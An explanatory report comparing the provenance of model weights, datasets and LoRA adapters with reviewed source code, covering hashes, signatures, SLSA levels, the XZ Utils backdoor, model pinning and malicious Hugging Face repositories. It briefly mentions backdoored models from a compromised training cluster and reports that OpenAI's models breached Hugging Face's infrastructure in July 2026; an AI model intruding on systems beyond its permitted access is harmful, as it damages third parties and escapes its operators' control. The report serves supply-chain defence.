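# Why model weights, datasets and LoRA adapters have weaker provenance than source code

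## What provenance is, and what weights, datasets and adapters are

Provenance is a checkable record of who published a file and how they made it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software on its way from author to user, defines it as a description of what entity built a file, what process it used and what the inputs were. This record matters because almost everyone who runs software or AI models runs files that strangers made. Developers download trained models, training datasets and small add-on files called adapters from model hubs, which are public sites such as Hugging Face that host these files. The provenance of these files is usually weaker than that of reviewed source code, partly because of how the files are made and partly because of what their publishers choose to record and sign.

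### Integrity, authenticity, safety and licence

A file has integrity if its bytes have not changed since some stated point. Integrity is little evidence of what happened before then. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) consider an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a model with a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Every user then receives exactly the bytes that left the cluster, so the file has integrity even though the model is compromised.

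Authenticity means that the named publisher actually published the file. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, an entry in a list of security risks for applications built on large language models, describes a scenario in which the model WizardLM disappears from public download and an attacker uploads a fake under the same name. A user's copy of the fake may match the uploaded file exactly and still not come from the named publisher.

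Provenance is also separate from safety. A correctly signed file can be harmful. On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), the files carried cryptographically valid signed statements of origin, which named the correct repository and publishing process. A file without a signature can also be safe. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 which found that publishers had used Hugging Face's signing feature for fewer than 2% of the models on the hub. Some of the rest are surely harmful, but others may be perfectly sound, since a missing signature only means that users lack one kind of evidence.

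Licence status concerns what a user may lawfully do with a file. OWASP lists it as a separate risk, noting that dataset licences may restrict use, distribution or commercialization. A dataset can have a complete, signed history and still carry a licence that prevents a company from building a commercial product on it. Licensing does depend on provenance in one respect, because a licence is valid only if the person who granted it had the right to do so, and establishing that right requires knowing where the material came from.

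### Five questions about a file

A careful user who downloads a file mostly wants to know which file it is, who published it, how it was made, what it was made from, and what it does.

Integrity concerns the first question and authenticity the second. Full provenance requires answers to the first four, linked so that they all concern the same file. It does not cover the fifth. SLSA explicitly excludes whether developers followed secure coding practices, and it does not address organizations that set out to produce malicious software. In ordinary software, the first four questions are still closely related to the fifth, for a reason explained after the basic terms are defined.

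### Source code, hashes, signatures and builds

Source code is text that programmers write in a language such as Python or C, and that other programmers can review and correct. A team keeps it in a repository and records each change as a commit, a snapshot with its own identifier. SLSA reserves the word "source" for material that people directly wrote or reviewed, and treats it as the start of the provenance chain.

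Computers often do not run source code directly. A compiler translates it into a compiled program, a long sequence of machine instructions that very few people can usefully read. The process of turning source code into something ready to distribute is called a build, and the file it produces for others to install is called a package.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's bytes. The widely used SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct two different files with the same hash. Two people can therefore check whether they have the same file by comparing hashes, though they learn nothing else about the file this way. Hashes also make pinning possible, which means requesting one fixed version by its hash or commit instead of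 by a name that the publisher could later point at something different.

A digital signature ties a file's hash to a key. The signer computes the signature from the hash and a secret private key, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature against the file. According to PyPI's *Security model and considerations*, part of the documentation of the Python Package Index (the main public registry of Python packages), a valid signature proves only that somebody had access to the signing identity at build time. The user still has to decide whether to trust that identity.

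An attestation is a signed statement about how someone made or checked a file, bound to that file's hash. For example, it might state that workflow X in repository Y published the file with hash Z. Nobody can alter the statement or attach it to a different file without invalidating the signature, but a valid signature doesn't guarantee that the statement is true or informative.

One way to check a build without trusting the builder is for a second party to repeat it and compare hashes. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party, given the same source code, build environment and build instructions, can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of the output. If the hashes match, the published package corresponds to that source, and a compromise could have gone unnoticed only if it affected both builds. If they differ, someone has either tampered with the package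 or failed to control some detail of the environment, such as a date that a build tool writes into the file.

Training tends to lack two related properties, determinism and bitwise reproducibility. A computation is deterministic if it gives the same result each time on the same machine and software. Bitwise reproducibility is stricter, because it requires identical bits on different hardware. SLSA also warns that if all rebuilders run the same flawed software, one attack can deceive every one of them.

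### One small package, from commit to download

The Python Packaging Authority, a group that maintains Python's packaging tools, publishes a demonstration package called sampleproject. Version 4.0.0 is small enough to follow from end to end.

The chain begins with a commit in the GitHub repository pypa/sampleproject. Suppose that one maintainer writes a change and another reads and approves it, as good practice requires. The commit then records the "from what" part of provenance, which is the text and who wrote it.

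A workflow, an automated script in the file release.yml of the same repository, then publishes the release. The script is public, so anyone can read its steps and partly answer the question "how was it made". The attestation that PyPI's *A sample Python project* lists for this release is a publish attestation, which identifies the workflow that uploaded the file. PyPI's *Attestation internals* distinguishes this from a second type, SLSA provenance, which is meant to trace a file back to its source. A user who has only a publish attestation must still trust that the workflow ran on the expected commit and followed its script.

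The question of who published the file has the firmest answer. The workflow makes a new key pair for signing instead of holding a permanent key. It sends the public key, along with a short-lived token from GitHub that states the workflow's identity, to a certificate authority run by the open-source project Sigstore. If the token is valid, the authority returns a certificate that binds the key to that identity. The workflow signs the file and can then discard the private key. Sigstore also records each signing event in a public log, so outsiders can look for signatures that should not exist.

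The package index now offers the source archive, a 5.8 kB file identified by a SHA-256 hash beginning 0ace7980. The name "sampleproject" is not enough to identify that exact file, because in SLSA's model a package name is mutable, and a registry resolves it to a specific immutable file at the time of the request.

The last step is a check on the user's own machine. PyPI's *Consuming attestations* demonstrates it on the release's other file, a ready-to-install format called a wheel. A command-line tool downloads the file and its provenance record, compares the publisher in the record with the repository address the user typed in, and verifies the file cryptographically against the attestation. The user has to know which repository to expect, or there is nothing to compare the record with. PyPI gives the example of a later release whose attestation names "pypa/evil-sampleproject". Even if the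 signature were valid, a user who remembered the earlier publisher would notice the change.

None of these steps shows what the code does. To find that out, somebody has to read the source, which in this case would take minutes, but only one person needs to do it well. SLSA's stated purpose is to increase trust that review performed on source code still applies to the file people eventually run. Provenance is meant to let most users rely on that review without reading anything themselves. The practice often falls short of this, but the design is coherent, and it depends on having readable source to review.

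### How training turns data into weights

A neural network is in effect a very long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers, called model weights, that determine how the model behaves. A large language model has billions of these weights.

Training sets their values. The weights usually start out random. The training program takes a passage of text, computes the model's prediction of each next word, and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. For every weight, calculus gives the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and the program moves the weight a little that way:

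w_new = w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η (eta) is a small step size. The program then repeats the process with the next batch of text, and a large run may do this millions of times. A saved set of weights is a checkpoint, and a released model is typically a checkpoint plus a few supporting files. People choose the data, the shape of the formula and the training settings, but the program computes the numbers in the checkpoint.

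Meiklejohn and colleagues map this process onto software. In their analogy, training data corresponds roughly to a subset of a program's dependencies (the outside components it uses), training code to source code, the training run to the build, and the finished model to the package. The analogy is useful, but the match between training code and source code is the weakest, and it matters most here. The same training code produces a model that behaves differently when the data changes. Much of what a programmer would put into source code enters a model through its data, so a reviewer who has read all the training code still knows rather little about the model.

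### What a dataset is

A training dataset is a collection of examples, such as documents, images with captions, or questions with model answers. Its makers usually filter the raw material and remove duplicates, and they sometimes add labels. Each of these choices changes what the model is trained on.

Some datasets contain the content itself, so a hash of the files identifies every example. Others are lists of links. LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion image-text pairs used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, consists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. A hash of that list identifies the addresses but not the images, which can change or disappear while the hash stays the same.

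Scale makes both forms hard to review. A person who looked at each pair in LAION-5B for one second, without sleeping, would need about 158 years. People can't review a collection of that size the way programmers review a commit, although they can use automatic filters and check samples.

### What a LoRA adapter is

Few organizations can afford to train a large model from scratch. Most take a base model that someone else has published and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight and produces a new checkpoint as large as the old one. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper method that freezes the base model's weights and trains a small set of extra weights to use with them.

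The weights of a network sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For one such matrix W, LoRA computes

W' = W + (α/r)BA

where W' is the matrix that the adapted model actually uses. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so that the product BA has the same shape as W and can be added to it. The number r, the rank, is small, often 8 or 16, and α (alpha) is a constant that sets how strongly the adapter acts. Take a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which holds 16,777,216 weights. With r = 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. An adapter for a whole model is a file of such B and A pairs, with a short configuration that gives r and α.

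The formula also shows that an adapter is incomplete on its own, because the file contains only B and A, while the behaviour depends on W'. Without W, nobody can say what the adapter does. With a different W of the same shape, the sum still computes but gives a different model. Cesarano and Monperrus write that serving software must load an adapter against the exact base checkpoint it was trained on, and that any other base version produces undefined behaviour. The question "from what" therefore has at least two answers for an adapter, the base model and the fine-tuning data, and each has its own history.

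Other derived files raise the same issue. A merged model combines the weights of several models, for instance by averaging them. A quantized copy stores a model at lower numerical precision so it can run on smaller machines. A derived file's lineage is the graph of models, datasets and processing steps that produced it.

### Symbolic and trained artifacts

In April 2026, Cesarano and Monperrus distinguished symbolic artifacts from trained artifacts, a difference that explains much of the contrast with software. Symbolic artifacts, such as training scripts and container images (bundles of a program with everything it needs to run), specify behaviour through explicit logic, and people can infer that behaviour by inspecting the contents or regenerating the file from source. Trained artifacts are model checkpoints and everything derived from them, including adapters, merged models and quantized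 copies. They encode behaviour in learned numbers, and inspection alone does not reveal that behaviour.

A compiled program is nearly as unreadable as a checkpoint, but it counts as symbolic under the second half of the test because someone can in principle regenerate it from readable source. Datasets don't fit neatly into either class. People can read individual examples, but they can't tell by reading them what a billion will do to a model.

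SHA-256 works on a checkpoint exactly as it works on a 5.8 kB archive, so the paper also overstates the difference when it says that existing tools can hash-verify symbolic artifacts but not trained ones. As the same paper explains later, a checkpoint's hash identifies the file but doesn't show what process produced it.

### The claim of weak model provenance

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, asserts in its 2025 entry on supply chains, LLM03, that there are "no strong provenance assurances in published models". It adds that model cards, the documents in which publishers describe their models, don't guarantee a model's origin. Meiklejohn and colleagues explain that publishers can lie in model cards because the claims come without proof. OWASP (2026) announced a new list in September 2026, and supply chain now ranks fourth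 according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

OWASP's sentence is an expert community's judgement, made without measurements, and it combines two kinds of weakness. The first is that some publishers do not sign their models, which they could start doing now. The second is harder to fix, because no one can read a checkpoint or exactly repeat the training run that produced it. The same entry recommends signatures and file hashes "to compensate for the lack of strong model provenance". These help establish which file a user has and who published it, but not how the publisher made the model or from what. This report tests the thesis that weights, datasets and adapters have weaker provenance than reviewed source code for both kinds of reason, and that better publishing practices would close only part of the gap.

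## How well source code meets the standard in practice

One objection to this thesis is that source code doesn't have good provenance either. Most people install compiled packages and never look at the source. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) starts from the problem that no one really knows how the packages correspond to their source, including the people who build them. Holger Levsen has worked since 2014 on repeatable builds for Debian, a free operating system with tens of thousands of packages, so he has no reason to disparage software. If checks on source code are mostly not carried out in practice, the contrast with trained models is much smaller than it looks.

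The case for source code rests on five claims, each with a known weakness: people can read it, changes show up as line-by-line differences, others can repeat the build, releases have fixed versions, and projects declare their dependencies.

### Reading the source, and Thompson's compiler

A program can contain a backdoor even if someone has carefully read every line of its source code and found nothing wrong, because the compiler could have put it there. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made this argument in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

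In his construction, the attacker first changes the compiler's source so that the compiler adds a hidden password whenever it compiles the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so the attacker then adds a second change that makes the compiler insert both changes into any new copy of itself that it compiles. Finally, the attacker compiles this source, installs the resulting program, and deletes both changes from the source. The source is now clean, but anyone who compiles it with the installed compiler gets a compiler with both changes. The trick is practical because developers often write a compiler in the language it compiles. The official Go compiler, for instance, is written in Go, so building it requires an earlier compiler in compiled form.

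David A. Wheeler answered the argument in the 2000s with a test he called diverse double-compiling. Let s be the compiler's source and A the suspect compiled compiler, which supposedly results from compiling s with itself. Let T be an unrelated compiler that can also compile s. The tester runs two compilations:

X = T(s), then Y = X(s)

X and A will usually have different bytes because T generates different machine code. But if T compiles s faithfully, X behaves as s specifies, so Y is what any compiler that behaves this way should produce from s. If A behaves this way too, it would produce the same bytes from s. If Y is identical to A, then A corresponds to its source. A mismatch is less conclusive, as with any rebuild. T can have flaws, but it must not contain an attack that produces the same hidden changes. The test also requires deterministic compilation, which is one reason it matters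 later whether anyone can repeat a training run.

Another reply is to stop relying on old compiled compilers. The Bootstrappable Builds project, which grew out of Reproducible Builds in 2016, starts from a very small program and uses it to build a slightly more capable one from source, and so on up to a modern compiler. Since 2022, developers have been able to build Guix, a Linux distribution, from a compiled seed of 357 bytes, which a person can check by hand. This takes a lot of work and doesn't yet cover every language. Kotlin's compiler, for example, depends on an earlier Kotlin compiler and on Gradle, a build tool that is itself hard to build entirely from source. The hardware and operating system that run the first step must also be trustworthy.

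Thompson's attack can therefore get past someone who only reads the source, but an independent rebuild would expose it. Somebody still has to read the source, s, because a backdoor written openly in it would pass Wheeler's test.

### Visible changes, and the XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools whose library, liblzma, is part of many Linux systems. On 29 March 2024, Andres Freund disclosed that its two latest releases contained a backdoor (*backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund 2024). He found it after noticing that logins through SSH, the standard tool for remote access, were using a lot of processor time, not by reviewing the code. On his machine, a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoored library and 0.3 seconds without it.

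The attacker, a co-maintainer who used the name Jia Tan, had put the backdoor in two places. Most of it was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. *The xz attack shell script*, an analysis of the attack, notes that according to the test directory's long-standing documentation, many of the files there were made by hand and had no better "source code" than the files themselves. A compression library needs odd binary files for testing, so another one did not stand out.

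The other part was a line in a build script called build-to-host.m4 that existed only in the release archives, the bundles that Linux distributions download and compile. During a build, the line ran a hidden script, which extracted code from the test files and added it to the library. The script first checked that it was running on 64-bit x86 Linux with particular tools, as part of a Debian or RPM package build. Freund thought the last condition was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. Once installed, the code redirected a function that the SSH server uses when it checks login keys.

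According to Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, a page by the project's original maintainer, the trigger was never in the repository, and the test files are harmless without it. A reviewer who read every change in the repository would have seen test files added but nothing that used them. Comparing the archive with the repository would have exposed the trigger, but such comparisons are noisy because archives of this kind routinely contain generated build files that the repository leaves out. In later review notes, the maintainer writes that ignoring build-to-host.m4 in the repository was correct, because the usual setup command adds it along with several similar files.

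Reviewers can also miss changes that are plainly visible in a line-by-line diff. The same notes describe a commit from February 2024 with a stray full stop at the start of a line in another build file. The line was part of a test for Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can access. The full stop made the test fail, so the build went ahead without that protection. The commit was public, but apparently nobody noticed the error until after the attack.

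The record of who wrote each change was also not entirely reliable. The commits were unsigned, and the two maintainers sometimes agreed to record work under each other's names. The maintainer found no sign of fraud, but the author field of a commit reflects a convention between colleagues and doesn't prove who wrote the change.

The commit history was more useful after the attack than before it. The maintainer reviewed Jia Tan's commits one by one, back to December 2022, and found that most were honest work. He didn't have to discard them all, because he could read each one and keep or remove it separately. He published the first full version of his notes on 29 May 2024, two months after the disclosure, along with clean releases.

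### Fixed versions

XZ Utils also had properly numbered releases, so within hours administrators knew to look for 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. However, "5.6.1" referred to two source archives with different contents. Jia Tan had created and uploaded the one that contained the malicious line. The other lacked that line, and Freund believed GitHub had generated it automatically from the repository.

A publisher can give different archives the same version number, but comparing hashes would have distinguished these two immediately. Checking the signatures would not have exposed the attack, because the attacker, Jia Tan, was authorized to sign the archives and the signatures correctly identified him as their publisher.

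### Repeatable builds in Debian

Debian provides the best evidence that people can repeat builds on a large scale. Its volunteers run two tests whose figures are easy to confuse. One is a stress test that builds each package twice under deliberately varied conditions and compares the bytes. The other takes the packages Debian distributes, recreates their recorded build environments, and checks whether rebuilding produces the same files. The results below are for 64-bit x86 packages.

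| Debian release | Test | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| bookworm | stress test | 96.9% |
| trixie | stress test, September 2025 | 96.9% |
| forky (in development) | stress test, June 2026 | 95.4% |
| trixie | rebuild of distributed packages, May 2026 | 95.6% |
| forky (in development) | rebuild of distributed packages, May 2026 | 97.2% |
| trixie security updates | rebuild of distributed packages, May 2026 | 82.7% |

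The bookworm row is the source of the claim in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) that over 96% of Debian's packages are reproducible. In the underlying count by Reproducible Builds, 33,222 packages passed and 697, or 2.0%, built with different bytes. Most of the remainder failed to build or fell outside the test, so fewer packages mismatch than the 96% figure implies.

The rebuilds of distributed packages matter more to users because they test the files people have installed. They are an easier test, though, since nobody deliberately varies the conditions. The weak result for security updates is a little worrying because people install those packages in the greatest hurry, although only 15 source packages account for the failures.

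Debian has also started to enforce the standard. In May 2026 its release team announced that Debian "must ship reproducible packages" (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). Its software now keeps new packages out of the next release if the project can't reproduce them, and blocks existing packages that stop being reproducible. In a follow-up message, Gevers allowed for exceptions, and older packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now. By Levsen's count, contributors had fixed 4,347 reproducibility bugs by then. The causes were mainly dates and folder names that build tools write into their output. He regards the last few per cent as "a political decision and nothing technical", which may be slightly optimistic, but the remaining problems do seem to be a matter of effort.

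Debian isn't typical. IzzyOnDroid, a collection of Android apps, had reached 66.7% by June 2026 according to Reproducible Builds (2026), and its maintainers considered that a milestone. Outsiders can't rebuild a company's software if it keeps the source secret. Even in Debian, the checking depends on few people. Levsen counted five or six groups that run the rebuilding software for it, and asked for more so that users would not have to trust him alone.

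Repeating the build would not have caught the XZ backdoor either. Debian had imported the bad archive, so an honest rebuild from it would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. Debian developer Lucas Nussbaum has since announced a service called Debaudit. According to the announcement carried by longform.social, it is meant to check that the source package itself is faithful before anyone compiles it.

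### Declared dependencies, and the LiteLLM compromise

Software projects normally list the outside packages they need, and tools can follow those lists automatically. Cesarano and Monperrus did this for 48 open-source projects commonly used to build AI systems. The projects declared 4,664 direct dependencies. Following the dependencies of those dependencies brought the total to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. Anyone can produce such a list, which is an advantage, but nobody is going to read all the code in those packages.

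A project's own list of dependencies can also miss one that matters. OpenSSH, the program the XZ attacker was targeting, doesn't use the compression library liblzma directly. But Debian and several other distributions modify OpenSSH to work with systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux machines, and a systemd library uses liblzma. Someone who studied only OpenSSH's published source would not have found this dependency.

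The tools that build and publish a package are another gap. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets programs use many different language models through one interface. Cesarano and Monperrus report that early in 2026, a compromised dependency in its publishing pipeline let attackers release a version with a backdoor that stole cloud passwords, SSH keys and the secrets of Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. Users would not have found the compromised dependency by inspecting the packages LiteLLM needs to run, because it was part of the publishing pipeline. The release also appeared under the correct name where users expected it.

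A signed attestation helps in such a case if the attackers steal a password and upload the file from their own computer. They can't produce a valid attestation from the project's usual workflow, so a user who requires one will reject the file. But if their code runs inside the workflow, the attestation will be valid and will name the right repository, as it did for the malicious TanStack files in May 2026. An independent rebuild could still reveal the extra code if that code isn't in the repository and the rebuilder doesn't use the same compromised tool.

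### What the SLSA levels require

SLSA turns these distinctions into graded requirements. Version 1.2 has separate levels for the build and the source, so a project can rank high on one and low on the other.

For builds, level 1 requires only that the publisher provide provenance, a description of how the package was built. The description may be unsigned, so it mostly helps against mistakes. At level 2, a hosted build service must run the build and sign the description, which makes later forgery much harder. Level 3 requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key inaccessible to the build steps, so that even a developer who controls the build script can't falsify the signed description.

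For source code, level 1 requires version control, and level 2 requires a preserved history with attestations about each revision. Level 3 requires the hosting system to enforce the project's stated rules continuously. Level 4 also requires two trusted people to review every change to the protected branches, the lines of development used for releases.

A strict build requirement would have made the XZ attack harder. Jia Tan made the archives himself, so a user who accepted only archives built from the repository by a hosted service would have refused them. He could have committed the trigger to the repository instead, but that would have exposed it to other readers. Two-person review might also have helped, but only if the second person had questioned a plausible test file.

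Level 3 gives less protection against a LiteLLM-style attack, because a compromised tool that the workflow calls is part of the build. The service will still accurately record that the expected workflow ran, and SLSA doesn't require the record to list every dependency of the build, even at level 3. No build level requires the result to be reproducible either, so a project can meet the highest level without the kind of evidence that Debian's rebuilds provide.

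### Signing on npm and PyPI

PyPI and npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, both accept provenance attestations, but neither requires them for every package. Most of the tooling behind these attestations comes from Sigstore. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 46 million signatures within 13 months of Sigstore's public release in 2021. That count doesn't show what share of npm or PyPI packages carry provenance, because one project can sign thousands of files while others sign none.

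A share of signed packages would also differ from Debian's percentages because it would measure how many publishers had made a statement about their files, not how many files somebody else had managed to rebuild. Liu and Tsai explain that a successful rebuild is stronger evidence because a dishonest publisher can validly sign a tampered file but can't make an independent rebuild match it.

The reasons for uneven adoption seem to be largely practical. Kalu and colleagues interviewed 17 security practitioners and found that Sigstore had spared them much of the trouble of managing long-lived keys. The practitioners still had difficulty fitting it into existing systems, and some worried about privacy. The researchers recruited through personal contacts and focused on current and prospective Sigstore users, so the interviews can't establish how common these problems are. The interviews do suggest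 that better tools would raise adoption, which is more hopeful than having no method at all.

### Review when AI writes the code

All of this depends on somebody having reviewed the source, which AI coding tools make less likely. A developer can now ask for a change, glance at several hundred lines of plausible code, and commit them. The repository will record the developer as the author, even though nobody has thought through the code as writing it used to require. Generated code that no one has read hardly counts as source in SLSA's sense, although it looks the same in the repository as code that someone has read.

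Two-person review is similarly weakened when the first person submits generated code without reading it closely, because the second is then really the only reviewer. A second AI system may find many errors that a tired person would miss, but it could miss some of the same errors as the system that wrote the code. It also can't take responsibility for the approval as a colleague can.

AI-written code weakens the other checks less. It is still text, so people can compare versions of it, compile it, and rebuild the package from it. They can also read what the AI system produced without repeating its work. A project that has neglected review can do it later, as the XZ maintainer did after wrongly trusting a colleague. AI-written code therefore reduces how much review people can safely assume has happened, but they can still review the code themselves.

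People have working ways to check source code but use them unevenly. A determined user can read a program, compare its release with its repository, rebuild it, and trace many of its dependencies, even if most users never do. A fair comparison should therefore be based on which of these checks a determined user can perform on weights, datasets and adapters.

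## Names that can point to different files over time

Users need to know which file they have before they can check anything about it. Model hubs have the tools to identify it because they run on Git, the version-control system that most software projects use. But programs usually load a model by name without using those tools, and the hub returns whatever the publisher most recently uploaded.

### How a model repository works

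Hugging Face keeps each model in its own Git repository. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has over 2.1 million models. A repository's address is an account name followed by a model name, such as "example-lab/reviews". Each repository usually contains the weights, a configuration file describing the network's shape, files for converting text into numbers, and a model card. Some also contain Python code.

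In Git, a commit's identifier is a hash that depends on the contents of every file in the repository. Weights are too large for Git to handle well, so the hub stores them separately and puts a small pointer file containing their SHA-256 hash in the repository. A commit therefore identifies the exact weights too, though indirectly.

A branch is a label attached to one commit. The default branch is usually named "main", and its label moves to the new commit whenever the publisher adds one. Loading software uses main unless the user specifies something else. Publishers can also label particular versions with tags, but they can move those too. Only a commit identifier always refers to the same contents.

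### The same line of code on two dates

Suppose a company runs a service that sorts customer reviews into positive and negative, and its code contains this line:

`model = AutoModel.from_pretrained("example-lab/reviews")`

On 3 March, main points to a commit beginning 4c1d, and the company's server downloads weights with a hash beginning 7be2. On 20 April the publisher retrains the model on newer reviews and uploads the result under the same filename. This moves main to a commit beginning 9fa0, and the new weights have a hash beginning d318. The next day the company starts a second server, which runs the same line and gets the new weights. The two servers may now give different results for the same review, even though nobody at the company has changed any code. The first server may also switch when it restarts, because the loading library normally checks the branch again and downloads files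 that have changed.

To pin the model, a developer adds the commit identifier (shortened here):

`model = AutoModel.from_pretrained("example-lab/reviews", revision="4c1d...")`

Both servers now request the March version. If the publisher has deleted it, the request fails, which is inconvenient but visible. To adopt the April version, someone has to edit this line, so the change appears in the company's history and a colleague can review it.

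A pin covers only one repository. A program that uses a LoRA adapter typically loads the base model and the adapter in separate steps, so it needs two pins. The user also relies on the hub to return the right bytes for the commit, unless they check the hash themselves.

That reliance began to look riskier in July 2026, when OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face's production infrastructure. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, the intrusion exploited the way Hugging Face processed datasets. That route of entry doesn't show that anyone altered a hosted model, but it doesn't rule it out. A user who had recorded a weights file's hash in June could download the file again and compare hashes, but with only the name, they would have to depend on Hugging Face's own investigation.

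### Package registries and APIs

PyPI and npm don't let a publisher replace a file under an existing version number. A maintainer who finds a mistake in version 4.0.0 has to release 4.0.1. A request for the latest version can still return something new, but a request for a particular file from 4.0.0 returns the original or fails. Many projects also keep a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of each dependency, so the installer can reject anything that doesn't match.

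Model publishers often put the version in the repository's name, as in "stable-diffusion-v1-5". They can still change the repository's contents, even though the name looks like a package version. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) notes that Hugging Face's documentation recommends pinning a commit, although the software doesn't require it. The paper also found no established equivalent of a lock file that ties a model's name to a verified hash. Datasets have a similar weakness because Hugging Face's library for loading them skips checksums by default to save time.

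These problems come from how hubs and loading libraries are designed, not from the nature of trained weights. A hub could forbid overwriting, and a loading library could write a lock file the first time it downloads a model.

People who use a model through an API send requests to the provider's computers and never receive a file they could check. Providers often offer a general name that moves to newer versions and a dated name for one version. The dated name resembles a pin, but users can't verify that it always refers to the same version. A provider could change the weights, their numerical precision, or the hidden instructions that accompany each request without changing the name.

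Users who suspect an unannounced change can send the same test questions every week and compare the answers, but they may not be able to prove it because answers often vary from one request to the next. Even a clear shift wouldn't show what the provider had changed.

### How projects refer to models

Few developers pin the models they use. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 open-source projects that use pre-trained models for their core functions and found that only 47 (12%) specified a model version. The number that had fixed the model's contents may be even lower, because the study counted version tags, which can later point to different files. Most of the models dated from 2019 to 2022, so habits may have improved since.

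It was often hard to tell which models a project used. In 236 of the projects, developers named their models only in the source code. Only 85 projects listed all their models in documentation or configuration files, and none of those 85 gave versions there. A tool can usually find conventional dependencies by reading one standard list, but the researchers sometimes had to trace a variable through several files to find a model's name.

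Developers also change models less often than they change ordinary libraries. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi et al., 2026) studied 4,988 releases of 323 projects. Developers added, removed or swapped a model in 406 of 2,814 transitions between releases (about 14%), and changed libraries roughly three times as often. They also tended to add new models without replacing old ones.

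A count of model changes in projects' release histories would not include cases where a publisher uploads new weights under the same name. If most projects don't pin a specific model version, their models can change more often than those histories suggest.

### Names that change hands

A model's address begins with an account name. If an owner abandons an account and the hub lets someone else register the name, that person can create a repository at the old address. Any program that still requests the old address will then download the new owner's files. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, drew attention to this problem in 2025.

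Pinning gives good protection here. If the new repository's owner has uploaded an exact copy of the old commit, the user gets the original contents. Otherwise the download fails.

An attacker can also imitate a name without taking it over. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information in text. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer identified a malicious imitation called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word. It reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list before Hugging Face disabled it, according to The Hacker News (2026). HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a similar malicious script.

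The page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that HiddenLayer considered these figures "almost certainly artificially inflated", so they are a poor guide to the number of victims. Attackers can fake popularity on a large scale. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that in late November 2026 the security company JFrog found accounts that had traded some 340,000 GitHub stars while promoting malware on GitHub and Hugging Face.

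Developers say they don't pay much attention to popularity. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who use them. Only 8.3% of the users rated likes as critical when choosing a model, and 13.9% rated download statistics as critical. But only 12.5% rated coming from a known organization as critical. This is more worrying, because the account name was the clearest sign that the Privacy Filter copy was fake.

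Pinning would not have helped someone who chose the fake repository. It also would not have kept the malware's behavior constant, because the harmful script fetched further instructions from an outside web page. The attackers could therefore change what the script did without making a new commit.

### Checking one version and loading another

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for image-generation models. Some models come with their own Python code, which the library should run only if the user has explicitly agreed. The security company Zafran found several ways around this protection. One was possible because vulnerable versions made two requests to the hub and checked the configuration only after the first. If someone changed the repository between the requests, the library could load code it had never checked.

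The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds in Zafran's tests, so an attacker would usually miss it, but with a popular repository some attempts would probably succeed. Other variants didn't depend on timing, because the check and the loader looked at different things. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Hugging Face fixed the identified flaws in version 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026, almost three months before Zafran published its findings.

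Pinning a commit should have prevented the timing attack, since both requests would have returned the same contents. It would not have helped when the check overlooked the harmful file. People face the same timing problem over much longer periods, since someone who inspects a repository on Monday and lets a program download the main branch on Tuesday may not get the version they inspected.

### The GGUF files of November 2026

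GGUF is a file format for running models on personal computers. It accounts for roughly 88% of the quantized models on Hugging Face, according to Pillar Security. A GGUF file contains the weights and usually a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model processes. Users don't normally see this text.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), published on 27 November 2026, describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models with a combined 2,428 downloads. The "victims" in the title are downloads, and one person can download a model several times.

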